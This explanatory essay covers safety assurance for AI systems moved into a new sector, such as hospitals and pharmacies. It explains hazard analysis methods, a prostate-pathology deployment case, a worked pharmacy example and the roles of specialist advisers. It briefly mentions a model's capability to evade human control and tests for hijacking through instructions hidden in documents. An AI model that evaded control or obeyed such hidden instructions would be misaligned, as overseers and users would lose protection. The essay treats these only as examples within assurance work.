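# Assuring AI systems in a new sector: specialist knowledge, validation and staged release

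## Why a system that is safe in one setting must be assured again in another

Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have done it for decades on reactors, railways and aircraft. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face the task more often because one AI product can move between fields with very little rebuilding. A company might sell a program that summarises business meetings, receive no serious complaints for a year, and then hear from a hospital that wants to use it for nurses' shift changes. The year without serious complaints is evidence about how the program performs in offices, but somebody has to work out how much of that evidence applies to a hospital ward.

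Offices and hospitals belong to different sectors. A sector is a field of work with its own tasks, customs, rules and kinds of harm. The company here is the developer, which builds the system, and the hospital is the deployer, which uses it. Some organisations are both.

### Basic terms

The operating context is the set of users, tasks, places, equipment and conditions for which someone claims a system is safe, such as English-speaking night nurses using the hospital's own tablets on one surgical ward. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its importance with a humanoid robot. The robot that helps residents of a retirement home may be physically the same as one in a factory, but the hazards and the measures against them differ. A hazard is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as the robot standing between a frail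 resident and the bathroom at night.

A failure mode is a particular way a system goes wrong, such as a summariser dropping the "not" from "not for resuscitation". Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. For example, a pedestrian detector trained on summer photographs might be used on people wearing thick coats in the snow.

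Process measures, such as the share of handover notes that list every allergy, show whether people did their work better. Outcome measures, such as the number of patients who have an allergic reaction, show whether the people being served fared better. If nobody reads the notes, they can improve while the reactions continue.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given operating context. The hospital's case for the summariser might argue that nurses check every summary against the chart, and offer a month of observation on the ward as evidence. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. The paper takes its definition from a UK defence standard, which ties the claim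 to "a specific application in a specific operating environment". If either the application or the environment changes, even a good safety case no longer shows that the system is acceptably safe.

### Upstream and downstream safety

Much of the public argument about AI safety concerns whether a model has dangerous capabilities, regardless of where people use it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this upstream safety, and gives as examples a model's ability to evade human control or produce instructions for making bombs. Downstream safety is the older engineering concern with whether a system is safe in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather.

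Whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether a system is safe in a particular setting must be assessed separately. A model can pass every upstream test and still leave a penicillin allergy out of a handover note. A neural network that detects wildfires from a satellite has no capability that would worry a security service, but people can die if it misses a fire. A ward may also use a summariser safely for years while the model inside it, through another product, helps someone who wants to build a weapon.

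Even upstream claims assume some context. One published threshold is that a model could significantly help a non-expert to develop known biological threats. Habli and colleagues point out that this assumes the non-expert has hostile intentions, the resources to act on the information, and access to the model through some product. They argue that the model cannot cause harm on its own.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, tend to rely on the absence of bad behaviour in tests around release. Aerospace engineers instead base their case on the decisions that made harm unlikely throughout development, and treat testing as one step among many. A developer who enters a new sector with only a clean evaluation has a weaker safety case, because the careful decisions behind the product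 were made for a different setting.

### Three gaps: data, serious errors and surrounding work

The first reason is that the data differ between settings. The meeting summariser learned from recordings of people sitting round a table and speaking more or less in turn. At a shift change, two nurses stand in a corridor and cover ten patients in eight minutes, talking over alarms in fragments like "bed six, MS overnight, obs fine". MS means morphine sulphate on one ward and multiple sclerosis on another. The summary is fluent even when the system has guessed what an abbreviation means, so a reader cannot tell which expansions were guesses.

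A medical benchmark called BRIDGE measured something like this gap. It tested 95 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on 87 tasks from real clinical data in nine languages. According to the summary in *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, even the strongest commercial models were unreliable on tasks that resemble everyday clinical documentation rather than exam questions.

What counts as a serious error can change even when the error rate doesn't. Suppose a retailer's chatbot gives a wrong answer in one conversation out of fifty. Most of these errors concern delivery dates, and the shop responds with refunds and apologies. A bank then licenses the chatbot, and the error rate stays the same. But one wrong answer advises a customer who has reported a payment she does not recognise to wait three working days, and by then a thief has emptied her account.

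Sectors also differ in what an answer may leave out. Office workers may value a summary for its brevity, but in medicine an omission can be a severe error. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases that physicians had sent to specialists for written advice. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, and a system made an error if it recommended a harmful action or omitted a needed one. Omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the severe errors, though that share is probably somewhat high because the automated grader was strict and often marked a step as missing when an answer implied it without stating it. Even so, a developer who tested only for false statements would have missed many of the severe errors.

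How much error is tolerable depends closely on what a system is used for. Habli and colleagues reproduce the safety requirements for a satellite wildfire alert service. It must place a fire within 200 metres of its true position, report it within three hours of its start and identify 95 per cent of the active fires that the instrument captures. It may raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. Each figure is tied to a hazard in firefighting, either a late response or a crew in the wrong place. A developer who moved the same image classifier to crop insurance would have to derive new requirements.

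The work people do around a system is easier to overlook because it lies outside the product. Suppose a large law firm drafts court filings with an AI tool, and a junior lawyer looks up every case that a draft cites. The tool occasionally invents a case, but the junior removes it, so the firm's filings contain no invented cases. A two-lawyer practice buys the tool on the strength of that record. The law, the documents and the tool's error rate are the same, but nobody at the practice looks up the citations, so invented cases can reach the court.

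Driverless trains are safe partly because of their surroundings. In their 2024 article, McDermid and colleagues observe that London's Docklands Light Railway runs in a partly controlled environment, where physical barriers keep people off the tracks and signals govern the traffic. A maker of driverless cars can learn little from the railway's good record, because a city street has neither the barriers nor the same control over traffic.

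Staff sometimes keep people safe through habits that depart from the written procedure. Habli and colleagues describe an analysis of drug infusions in intensive care, where the written procedure requires a prescription before a nurse gives the drug. In an emergency, or when the doctor is too busy to write one, the nurse may give the drug on the doctor's verbal instruction and the prescription follows later. A system that would not run without an electronic prescription would enforce the procedure, but could delay a drug that the patient needs at once.

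### What carries over

A move to a new sector does not send a developer back to the beginning. General capability carries over, within the limits of the new data: a model that can read long documents and follow instructions in one sector can do so in the next. Much of the security testing carries over as well, such as attempts to hijack the system with instructions hidden in a document, provided that the model and its connections stay the same. (A hospital that links the summariser to its prescribing software has made a connection that nobody has tested.)

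Engineering methods transfer best from one setting to another. McDermid and colleagues argue in the 2024 article that established safety principles still apply to autonomous systems, including the search for single points of failure, which are parts whose breakdown alone can cause an accident. The methods need additions for machine learning, where developers train a system on examples without defining its objective directly.

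When a system moves to a new setting, its list of hazards, measured error rates and thresholds for acceptable performance do not carry over. Neither do the claims that the test data resemble real use and that a person will catch mistakes. At best, these were true of the old setting. Human workers make such moves easier by filling in what nobody told them. In an example from McDermid and colleagues, a person asked to drive from York to London works out the details on the way. An autonomous system has to decide those details itself, without the driver's understanding of the world.

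### Whether more capable models make the work unnecessary

Some observers expect the need for sector-specific work to shrink. They think specialised products mostly add knowledge, which general models acquire as they improve, so money spent on tailoring is lost when the next model comes out.

General models have outperformed specialised medical AI in several evaluations. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared general models with products sold to clinicians. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, the version in *Nature Medicine* tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models won all three evaluations. Marginal Revolution (2026), an economics blog, called the result unsurprising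 and said the general point is a big reason why Emergent Ventures, a grant programme, quickly rejects a fair number of proposals. *LiveMedBench* (2026), which graded 38 models, also found general-purpose models consistently ahead of medical ones.

*Medmarks* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning, which is further training on medical material, improved models over their own starting versions on most of the datasets. One tuned model narrowly lost to a newer general model on one part of the suite, by 0.552 to 0.559, but beat it on the open-ended part, by 0.476 to 0.413. Tuning seems to help, but progress in general models can offset some of the gain within a generation.

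All this bears on whether to build a specialised model, which is a separate decision from whether to assure a system for its sector. A hospital that picks the best general model still has to find out how that model behaves on its wards. The abstract in *Nature Medicine* also calls for independent, real-world evaluation before AI tools enter clinical settings.

The medical result is also in dispute. In the peer-review file for *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, a reviewer of the first version saw "fundamental flaws" in its design and inferences, but allowed that the basic observation about high scores might be right. Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools in mid-2026 and found the opposite order. Potentially severe errors appeared in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system, and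 the clinical tools, which look up medical sources before answering, had the lowest rates. A hypothetical adviser who recommended nothing would have had a rate of 37 per cent. Prompts that asked for complete advice helped the general models but made the clinical tools worse. Wu and colleagues think this is probably because the tools' makers had already written careful instructions for medical use. If they are right, part of the clinical tools' lead came from work specific to medicine.

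An AI system can also be capable without being reliable. Suppose an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps, succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt. Its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its chance of succeeding every time is p^k. With p at 0.9 and k at 10, the chance of at least one success is almost exactly 1, but the chance of ten straight successes is about 0.35. The first probability matters to a researcher who needs only one good answer, while the second matters on a hospital ward where the agent must get it right for all ten patients. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026) found only small improvements in overall reliability over 24 months of model development. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, although robustness and safety generally improved with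 size. Models released since the paper may be more reliable.

More benchmarks of this kind will not decide the matter, because they score answers against a key or a list of criteria and so are process measures at best. Simon Spichak, who covered the dispute for the medical publisher JMIR, points to a lack of independent evaluations and of real-world data on whether either kind of tool improves patient outcomes. A better test would put successive general models, without any sector work, into silent trials in sectors their developers had never studied. In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases but its output is hidden from the people deciding them. Specialists would count the severe errors, and controlled trials of the models that passed would compare outcomes with and without sector work. If severe errors fell about as fast as general scores rose, and specialists stopped finding failure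 modes that the developer had missed, sector work could be reduced to a short check. If the remaining errors came mostly from omissions, inconsistency and the work around the system, more capable models would still need sector work.

The evidence so far suggests that more capable models narrow the data gap most and the gap in surrounding work least. In a randomised study with 101 physicians, Wu and colleagues found that help from GPT-5.4 improved the physicians' plans, but the physicians left out many of its sound recommendations and still scored below many AI systems working alone. It is not clear that a stronger model would have changed what they left out. Similarly, a model that is better at law does not give the small practice a junior lawyer. Proving that sector assurance is unnecessary would also require doing much of that assurance.

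The work has a natural order, though people often have to return to earlier steps. The developer and deployer first define the use and list its hazards. They then choose specialists who have worked in the sector, give them a role, and draw out what they know but have never written down. That knowledge guides the search for failure modes specific to the sector and then the building of tests. Deployers, regulators and outside evaluators all help check the results and set the terms of use. Workplace trials come next, first silent and then controlled. The system is then released in stages, and at each stage it must meet a set requirement before it reaches more users or harder conditions. The same rule applies to later changes. Finally, somebody has to judge whether the finished safety case supports its claim.

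## Defining the use and listing its hazards

Aircraft engineers have become very good at checking that flight software meets its requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no modern aircraft has had an accident because that checking failed. They attribute accidents involving flight software to flawed requirements, which often result from a missed or misjudged hazard. Their example is the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the danger that one faulty sensor would trigger software that pushed the nose down.

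A company that trains a general-purpose model cannot define its customers' uses or list the hazards, because it does not know where they will use the model. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore leave this work to whoever builds the application. In practice, that developer needs help from the deployer, who knows the ward or shop where the system will be used.

### Writing down the intended use

An intended-use statement sets out what the system is for, who may use it and under what conditions. It also lists the uses the developer excludes and describes the fallback, which is what people do when the system stops or a case falls outside its intended use.

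*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) starts its method from much the same information. One of its examples is a robot that carries parcels around an office but cannot load or unload them, so the statement has to give that job to a person. The conditions need enough detail to show differences that affect safety. For the office, they should specify whether any doors are translucent, because some sensors cannot detect translucent doors. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, they should distinguish adults from children. But each added distinction multiplies the combinations of conditions that somebody must analyse.

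In medicine the conditions include equipment and local policy. A companion guide, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), asks the developer of a cancer-screening system to name the types and settings of X-ray machine that the system accepts. The guide also mentions models that predicted deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care. The models' results depended heavily on whom a hospital admitted, and admissions varied with demand and capacity. A shortage of beds could therefore take a hospital outside a model's operating context even if the software stayed the same.

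Excluding a use does not stop people from attempting it. If a pharmacy's AI assistant is not meant for questions about children, parents will still ask them. SACE has a separate stage in which developers show that the system detects when it reaches the limits of its permitted conditions and responds safely.

### Mapping the work as people do it now

The team next watches the work and maps it as a series of steps, with the people, equipment and information at each one. The map should include the checks people make on each other and the shortcuts they take when busy, even if they aren't in any procedure. Following SACE, the team then marks the points where the system needs information about its surroundings and the points where it must choose what to do.

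The map keeps the team from studying the algorithm alone, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider a common mistake. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the safety consultancy Adelard for Britain's nuclear regulator, also recommends examining the whole system before the AI component. Adelard points out that AI applications generally lack a specification of what they should do, which makes hazard analysis very difficult. The surrounding work is often easier to specify. Hospital staff may have no exact definition of a good handover summary, but they know that the incoming nurse must learn about every allergy before giving a drug.

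### Three ways to search for hazards

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts examine each part of a system to work out how it could fail, with what effect and how often. For the program that summarises nurses' shift changes, they would find that a microphone can cut out or that the speech recogniser can drop the word "not". *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) describes FMEA as a long-standing reliability method whose uses include the space shuttle.

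Many teams rank possible failures by multiplying scores from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. A failure that scores 10, 2 and 2 gets 40, while one that scores 4 on each gets 64. A rare but deadly failure can therefore rank below a more common, less serious one, so teams also need to review severity separately.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team from several disciplines looks for departures from what people intended. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes the method, which came from the chemical industry and involves applying each of a list of guide words, such as "no", "too much" and "too little", to the design. SHARD, a variant for computer systems, applies "omission", "commission", "early", "late" and "incorrect" to each flow of information. Applying "late" to the shift-change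 summary raises the possibility that it arrives after the nurse has begun her round. An FMEA of the software could easily miss that, because every part may be running at normal speed.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a control problem. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. Next, they look for unsafe control actions, in which a controller fails to act, acts when it should not, acts at the wrong time or stops at the wrong time. Finally, they work out what could cause each one. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), analysts can trace every resulting requirement back to a hazard and a loss.

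On the ward, STPA could reveal that nurses no longer ask questions at the handover because they expect the summary to cover everything. The nurse in charge has then lost a source of feedback, even though no part has failed and no message is late. STPA is weak at ranking hazards because it does not estimate how likely they are.

The usual objection to STPA is its cost, which *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) treats as the main limit on its use. Even a small analysis can be worthwhile, though. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and Google itself judged in hindsight that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Language models can draft parts of the analysis, but the drafting tool then needs checking too. *Who Analyses the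 Analyser?* applied STPA to such a tool, and one of the hazards it identified was that a report could be emailed with validation errors unresolved.

A small team could reasonably apply the SHARD guide words to the whole map, use STPA on the few decisions that could seriously hurt someone, and keep FMEA for equipment and software. All three methods need a participant who knows the work.

### A pathology system in UK hospitals

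*A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) contains an unusually detailed hazard analysis of a medical AI system in use. The system, the Paige Prostate Suite, examines digital images of biopsy slides. One tool marks a slide as suspicious or not, points to the single spot most likely to contain cancer, and overlays a map of the suspicious tissue. Another gives the cancer a Gleason score, which helps doctors choose a treatment. The ARTICULATE PRO project introduced the suite at three National Health Service (NHS) trusts, and the analysis draws on one of them.

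Clinicians, machine-learning specialists and safety engineers set out the steps from biopsy to diagnosis, then applied the SHARD words to them. Under "omission" they listed a slide with cancer that the system passes as clear, under "commission" a false alarm, and under "late" a delayed result. They found no hazards under "early" and five under "incorrect": a pointer on healthy tissue, three kinds of error in the map, and a Gleason score that differs from the pathologist's. With help from the pathology department's IT manager, the researchers then applied the words to the data passing between computers to find causes.

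The team rated likelihood on three levels and severity on four, from "negligible" to "significant", which meant death or permanent harm. A significant hazard counted as a moderate risk if its likelihood was low and as a major risk otherwise. The team had to reduce every major risk, but could leave a moderate one alone if it explained why the benefits outweighed the risk. None of the eight hazards was rated a major risk.

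The severity of each hazard depended on how the hospital worked. The hospital takes several samples from each patient and cuts three sections from each sample, and the sections go on two slides, so a wrong result on one slide may not change the diagnosis. A delayed result was rated negligible because pathologists could report without the AI, although a software engineer might have called it a serious failure.

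The clearest danger from the pathway was that a result could be attached to the wrong patient. The hospital did not want the Paige system to have direct access to patients' identities, so its software removed them before sending a slide and matched the result to the patient afterwards. A matching mistake could give one man another man's result, even if the algorithm had read both slides correctly. The hospital's IT staff reduced this risk by creating a unique link to each patient's results. The difference over Gleason scores also came partly from the workflow, which used the detection and grading tools together.

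Regulatory approval had not settled these matters. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved the detection tool only for use after the pathologist's own reading, and had not approved the grading tool. The American version also lacked the map. The British and European marks covered both tools and let pathologists consult the detection tool during their reading, as the hospital's workflow did. No regulator could have examined every hospital's computer systems, and each arrangement creates different opportunities to mix up patients. One trust connected the suite directly to its laboratory records, another went through a specimen-tracking system, and the third exported images to the cloud each day.

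Jia and colleagues' comparison with the developer's hazard log lists an extra control against mismatched results, four more precise versions of a hazard already in the log, and one risk that had fallen because of the map. This supports a more modest claim than their conclusion that they found new hazards which nobody could have identified during development. The researchers lacked data on how often each event happened, so the ratings are expert judgements. Two of the seven authors had worked for Paige.

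A larger gap is over-reliance by pathologists, which Jia and colleagues recognise as a potential hazard but leave to future work. For seven of the eight hazards, one of the controls is an instruction that the pathologist makes the final decision. If pathologists came to trust the system too much, all seven of these controls would weaken together. In an earlier study that tested the suite without the map, one pathologist changed a correct finding of cancer to benign after the system pointed to healthy tissue on a cancerous slide.

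### From a hazard to a testable requirement

Of the two York methods for the next task, SACE applies to the whole system, and AMLAS applies to requirements allocated to a machine-learning component.

SACE describes a hazardous scenario as a combination of a situation, a state of the surroundings and a decision. For example, a robot is following its planned path, an object is in the way, and the robot keeps its speed and direction. To find such scenarios, the team makes a table of what is actually there, what the system has detected and each action it could take. The method also identifies bad decisions based on correct information. In one example, an insulin pump detects that a patient's blood sugar has risen but doesn't change the infusion rate.

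Each scenario then leads to a requirement in a fixed sentence pattern, with a condition, a trigger and a response. For instance, while the robot is moving, it must sound a warning when a person is present, which a tester can check.

AMLAS shows how such a requirement becomes more technical on its way down. Suppose a driverless car must not hit people at a crossing:

1. The car's object detector receives a requirement in ordinary terms. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions.
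2. The developers translate this for the model, which draws a box around each pedestrian. No box may be more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would hold the whole person.
3. Engineers can now measure the boxes on labelled pictures, and a failure on a picture leads back to a danger on the road.

How good a component needs to be depends on the rest of the system. If a separate, conventional sensor also detects pedestrians, the model may not need to be as good. A human check can also lower the requirement, but the team must allow for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

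The team also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The AMLAS guidance, by Hawkins and colleagues, suggests comparing the new system with the existing one, looking for limits in standards, and asking people who know the sector. For cancer screening, the acceptable rates of missed cancers and false alarms should take account of how well human experts do the same task.

AMLAS assumes that the system-level requirements it starts from are right. If the hazard analysis missed the mismatched patient records, a flawless AMLAS process would miss them too. It was also designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release, particularly models that sort things into classes, so it fits a chatbot's free text less well. It also takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applied it to an emergency brake for cars, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence. Even then, McDermid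 and colleagues acknowledge that neither method is precise about how much evidence is enough.

### A worked example: the pharmacy assistant

Suppose a pharmacy wants an assistant that drafts answers to customers' written questions about their medicines. The intended use covers adults asking about medicines the pharmacy has dispensed to them. It excludes questions about emergencies, pregnancy and children's medicines. A pharmacist checks and sends every answer. If the assistant is unavailable or a question falls outside the intended use, the pharmacist phones the customer.

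The table uses the severity scale from the pathology study, in which "moderate" means severe harm from which the person should recover.

| Hazard | Cause | Severity | Who would notice | Control | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An urgent question waits overnight | A customer with a swollen face uses the form after closing time | Significant | Nobody until morning | The form shows the emergency number first and closes when no pharmacist is on duty | Staged messages at all hours, including holidays |
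| The draft uses the wrong person's record | A mother asks about her son's medicine from her own account | Significant | Perhaps nobody, because the name matches the account | The form asks who will take the medicine, and sends children's questions to the pharmacist | Trials with families who share an account |
| The draft misses a dangerous combination | A hospital clinic supplies the customer's blood thinner, so it is not on the pharmacy's record | Significant | The pharmacist, if she asks about other medicines | The assistant asks for a full list before it drafts an answer | Test cases with medicines missing from the record |
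| The pharmacist sends a wrong answer without reading it properly | Forty drafts are waiting and the last hundred were fine | Up to significant | The customer, possibly after taking the medicine | A limit on drafts per hour, with a second check for high-risk medicines | The share of planted errors that pharmacists catch at busy times |
| The draft says an antibiotic can be taken with milk when milk weakens it | The model confuses two antibiotics | Moderate | The pharmacist, if she checks the leaflet | The assistant copies food advice from the leaflet | A comparison of drafts and leaflets for every antibiotic in stock |

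The pharmacy can estimate some likelihoods from its own records, such as how often messages arrive after closing time. It will have to guess at others until it runs a trial.

One requirement for the overnight hazard could be that the service shows the emergency number within five seconds when a customer describes trouble breathing or a swollen face. If a model has to recognise those messages, the developer needs a target, perhaps that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. A model that misses exactly 1 in 100 has a 0.99^100, or 37 per cent, chance of missing none of 100 test messages. With 300 messages, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Missing none of 300 is therefore fairly good evidence that the model meets the target, provided that the test messages resemble what customers write. Showing the number to everyone before they type is the better first control because it needs no model.

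A weaker team might have listed hallucination, bias, out-of-date knowledge, offensive language and malicious prompts. These are all real problems with language models, but a bank could use the same list unchanged. Because the list omits customers, closing times and shared accounts, a team using it would only run more tests of the model and would not think to change the form's opening hours.

A reviewer can test a hazard list by assuming that every output is correct and counting the hazards that remain. The urgent question would still wait overnight, but the weaker team's list would have no hazards left, except perhaps a malicious prompt that extracts correct but private information. The pathology list also does rather poorly. Only the delayed result clearly remains, although the list includes the mismatched records among the causes. If no hazards remain, the team has usually studied the product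 but not the work it is used in.

### Finding the sector's own rules

Most sectors with serious hazards already have rules about them, many of which don't mention AI. A developer can start by asking who licenses the product, the premises and the workers. The deployer's safety officer will know which documents need signatures before a new system goes live. Published safety cases from the same sector are also useful for the standards they cite.

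The pathology study shows how several standards and guidance documents can apply to one system. An NHS standard, DCB0160, requires a safety case. ISO 14971 covers risk management for medical devices, and ISO 15189 covers the quality and competence of medical laboratories. The NHS has also published *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, an adaptation of AMLAS under which manufacturers should identify the full range of hazards in a clinical pathway.

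Carmakers have ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in road vehicles, and BSI, Britain's national standards body, has published a worked example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025). In the nuclear sector, Adelard lists a joint paper on AI from the British, Canadian and American regulators. Rules can also determine what a supplier can sell. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software on its own. An AI supplier therefore cannot get its product certified before finding an aircraft for it.

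### Narrowing the use or staying out

*Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) recommends settling whether an autonomous system is feasible before spending heavily on it. A good time to decide is when the team lists the hazards, because stopping will be harder once the product is built.

The case for staying out is strong when a hazard could kill someone, nobody would notice in time, and the model itself is the only control. It is stronger still if the team cannot gather evidence without exposing people to the hazard. Suppose the pharmacy's owner proposes sending the drafts without a pharmacist's check. Nobody would then catch the dangerous combination before it reached the customer, so the owner should not do this until the service has another reliable way to catch it.

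A narrower use is often enough. Bloomfield and Rushby describe systems that a separate, simpler guard keeps within a safe region of operation. Adelard mostly sets aside AI that continues to learn in use, because somebody would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe. The pharmacy might narrow its use by opening the form only when a pharmacist is on duty.

Refusing also has drawbacks, so the team should compare the proposed system with the service people get now. If the pharmacy's telephone goes unanswered for most of Saturday, some customers are already guessing about their medicines. A version that answers only simple questions, and only on Saturdays when a pharmacist is there to check, might be safer than the current service.

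## Choosing specialists and giving them a role

Most of the hazards in the pharmacy table would be obvious to someone who had worked behind the counter, but a software engineer might not know about them. A developer without that knowledge has to get it from specialists, people with working experience of the sector, including counter staff as well as professors of pharmacy.

### Five arrangements

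A developer can pay a panel of specialists to do set tasks, such as grading 200 answers. Panels are quick to assemble and can cover many workplaces, but their members usually see only questions and answers on a screen, not people using the product. An advisory council has fewer, more eminent members, who meet occasionally to discuss policy and seldom have time to read hundreds of answers.

A pharmacist hired by the developer can object while the engineers are making a bad design decision. But she depends on the company for her salary, and her knowledge of counter work slowly goes out of date. Some developers place their own engineers with a customer. An engineer who spends Saturday in the pharmacy will see the queue and hear the unanswered telephone, and he can change the software that evening. He may also mistake one pharmacy's habits for the whole sector's. In joint development, the developer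 and deployer design and test the system together. This takes the longest and probably teaches the developer the most, though both sides come to want the product to succeed.

| Arrangement | Cost | Depth | Speed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid panel | Moderate, rising with each task | Fairly shallow | Weeks | Moderate, if members have other income |
| Advisory council | Low | Broad, with little detail | Slow between meetings | Moderate, because the developer usually picks the members |
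| Hired staff | High and continuing | Deep, but it dates | Same day, once hired | Low |
| Engineers placed with a customer | High for each customer | Deep for one workplace | Days | Low |
| Joint development | High for both sides | Deepest | Months or years | Mixed, because the deployer can walk away but has invested in the product |

These are rough judgements, and a developer can combine arrangements. OpenAI uses at least three for mental health. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. The company also has an advisory council, and Gizmodo reported that it hired a full-time psychiatrist in March 2025.

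The maker of the pharmacy assistant could place an engineer in one pharmacy for a month, then pay a dozen pharmacists from other places to say which of the engineer's observations hold where they work.

### What specialists do, and whether they can stop a release

Developers often ask specialists for "input", which can mean several jobs. Specialists can set requirements, such as which questions the assistant must pass to a pharmacist. They can write test cases, grade answers, or try to break the system by posing as customers who leave out important facts. They can also approve or refuse release.

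The jobs suit different people. An experienced pharmacist may be the best grader, while a counter assistant who has heard many excuses for early repeat prescriptions may be better at finding ways to make the system fail. The person who writes the model answers should not be the only grader, because they will tend to favour answers that resemble their own.

OpenAI reports that more than 170 clinicians wrote ideal responses, analysed the model's responses, rated the responses for safety, and gave guidance on the overall approach in 2025. It does not list approving release among their tasks. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) does not give the council that job either. It says the members advise and pose questions, and adds, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

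A dispute over erotic content tested that arrangement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT in October 2025. The council unanimously objected in January 2026, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Members argued that the feature could foster unhealthy emotional dependency and that minors would get round the age checks. OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

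The advisers got the result they wanted, but they had no power to bring it about. Staff and investors also objected, and the age-detection system was making errors. If the investors had been enthusiastic and the age checks had worked, the same unanimous advice might have changed nothing.

A specialist's advice carries less weight if she can't delay the release, because the developer knows what a delay will cost, while the harm is uncertain and will fall on someone else. It carries even less if it comes after the company has built the feature and perhaps announced it. She may also never learn whether anyone fixed the problem she raised, unless she can hold the release until someone answers her.

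Giving specialists a veto could let one overcautious person keep a useful product from people who have nothing better. A workable compromise is to let named specialists pause a release on stated grounds, such as an uncontrolled hazard that could kill someone, until a senior manager answers in writing. For the most serious hazards, the pause should last until new evidence satisfies the specialists or an agreed outside reviewer. The developer remains legally responsible in both cases.

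### Whom to choose

The University of York's assurance programme supported 22 demonstrator projects in nine sectors, from ambulance dispatch to quarrying. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed how the projects involved people. Consulting stakeholders was one of the most common practices. A maritime project held a panel on adopting AI, and a project on robots for assisted living surveyed medical staff, caregivers and potential users. But some projects consulted stakeholders such as manufacturers without considering future users, and the paper recommends involving both.

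Only one of the 22 projects used a method for understanding the wider work around the system. That project, ASSIST, adapted an AI platform from the company Corti, already piloted in Copenhagen, for the Welsh Ambulance Service. The team observed and interviewed people to learn about their tasks, tools, surroundings and organisation, and drew a "people map" of everyone with a stake in the system. Another project, on when drivers take back control from a car, called its framework human-centred because it studied drivers and involved users in the evaluation. Preston and colleagues think this was not enough because the project did not consider the wider system.

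The reviewers work at the York centre that grew out of the programme, and their conclusions are reflections on practice. They did not measure whether projects that involved more people produced safer systems. Still, a people map takes little effort and would show developers whom they have forgotten. For the pharmacy assistant, it would include the delivery driver, the receptionist at the doctor's surgery and the daughter who manages her father's tablets.

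A panel needs both front-line and senior people. A chief pharmacist knows the law and past accidents, but she may describe the written procedure rather than what staff actually do. A pharmacy assistant knows which steps people skip. If their accounts differ, the developer should watch the work before deciding whom to believe.

Specialists should come from countries and workplaces like those where the system will be used. A pharmacist from Madrid can't say what a customer in Leeds will do at midnight, and someone from a large hospital may assume that a colleague is always there to check. OpenAI's figure of 60 countries doesn't show whether many of the clinicians came from just a few of them. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement between raters, warns that similar experts may agree closely because they share biases. It recommends documenting the raters' backgrounds,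 training and recruitment.

To check a specialist's competence beyond their CV, the developer can confirm any professional licence with the body that issued it and ask when the person last did the work. It can then set a short trial with some planted mistakes, and repeat a few cases a week later to see whether the person gives the same answers. Someone who misses the mistakes may still be good at another job, such as describing how customers behave.

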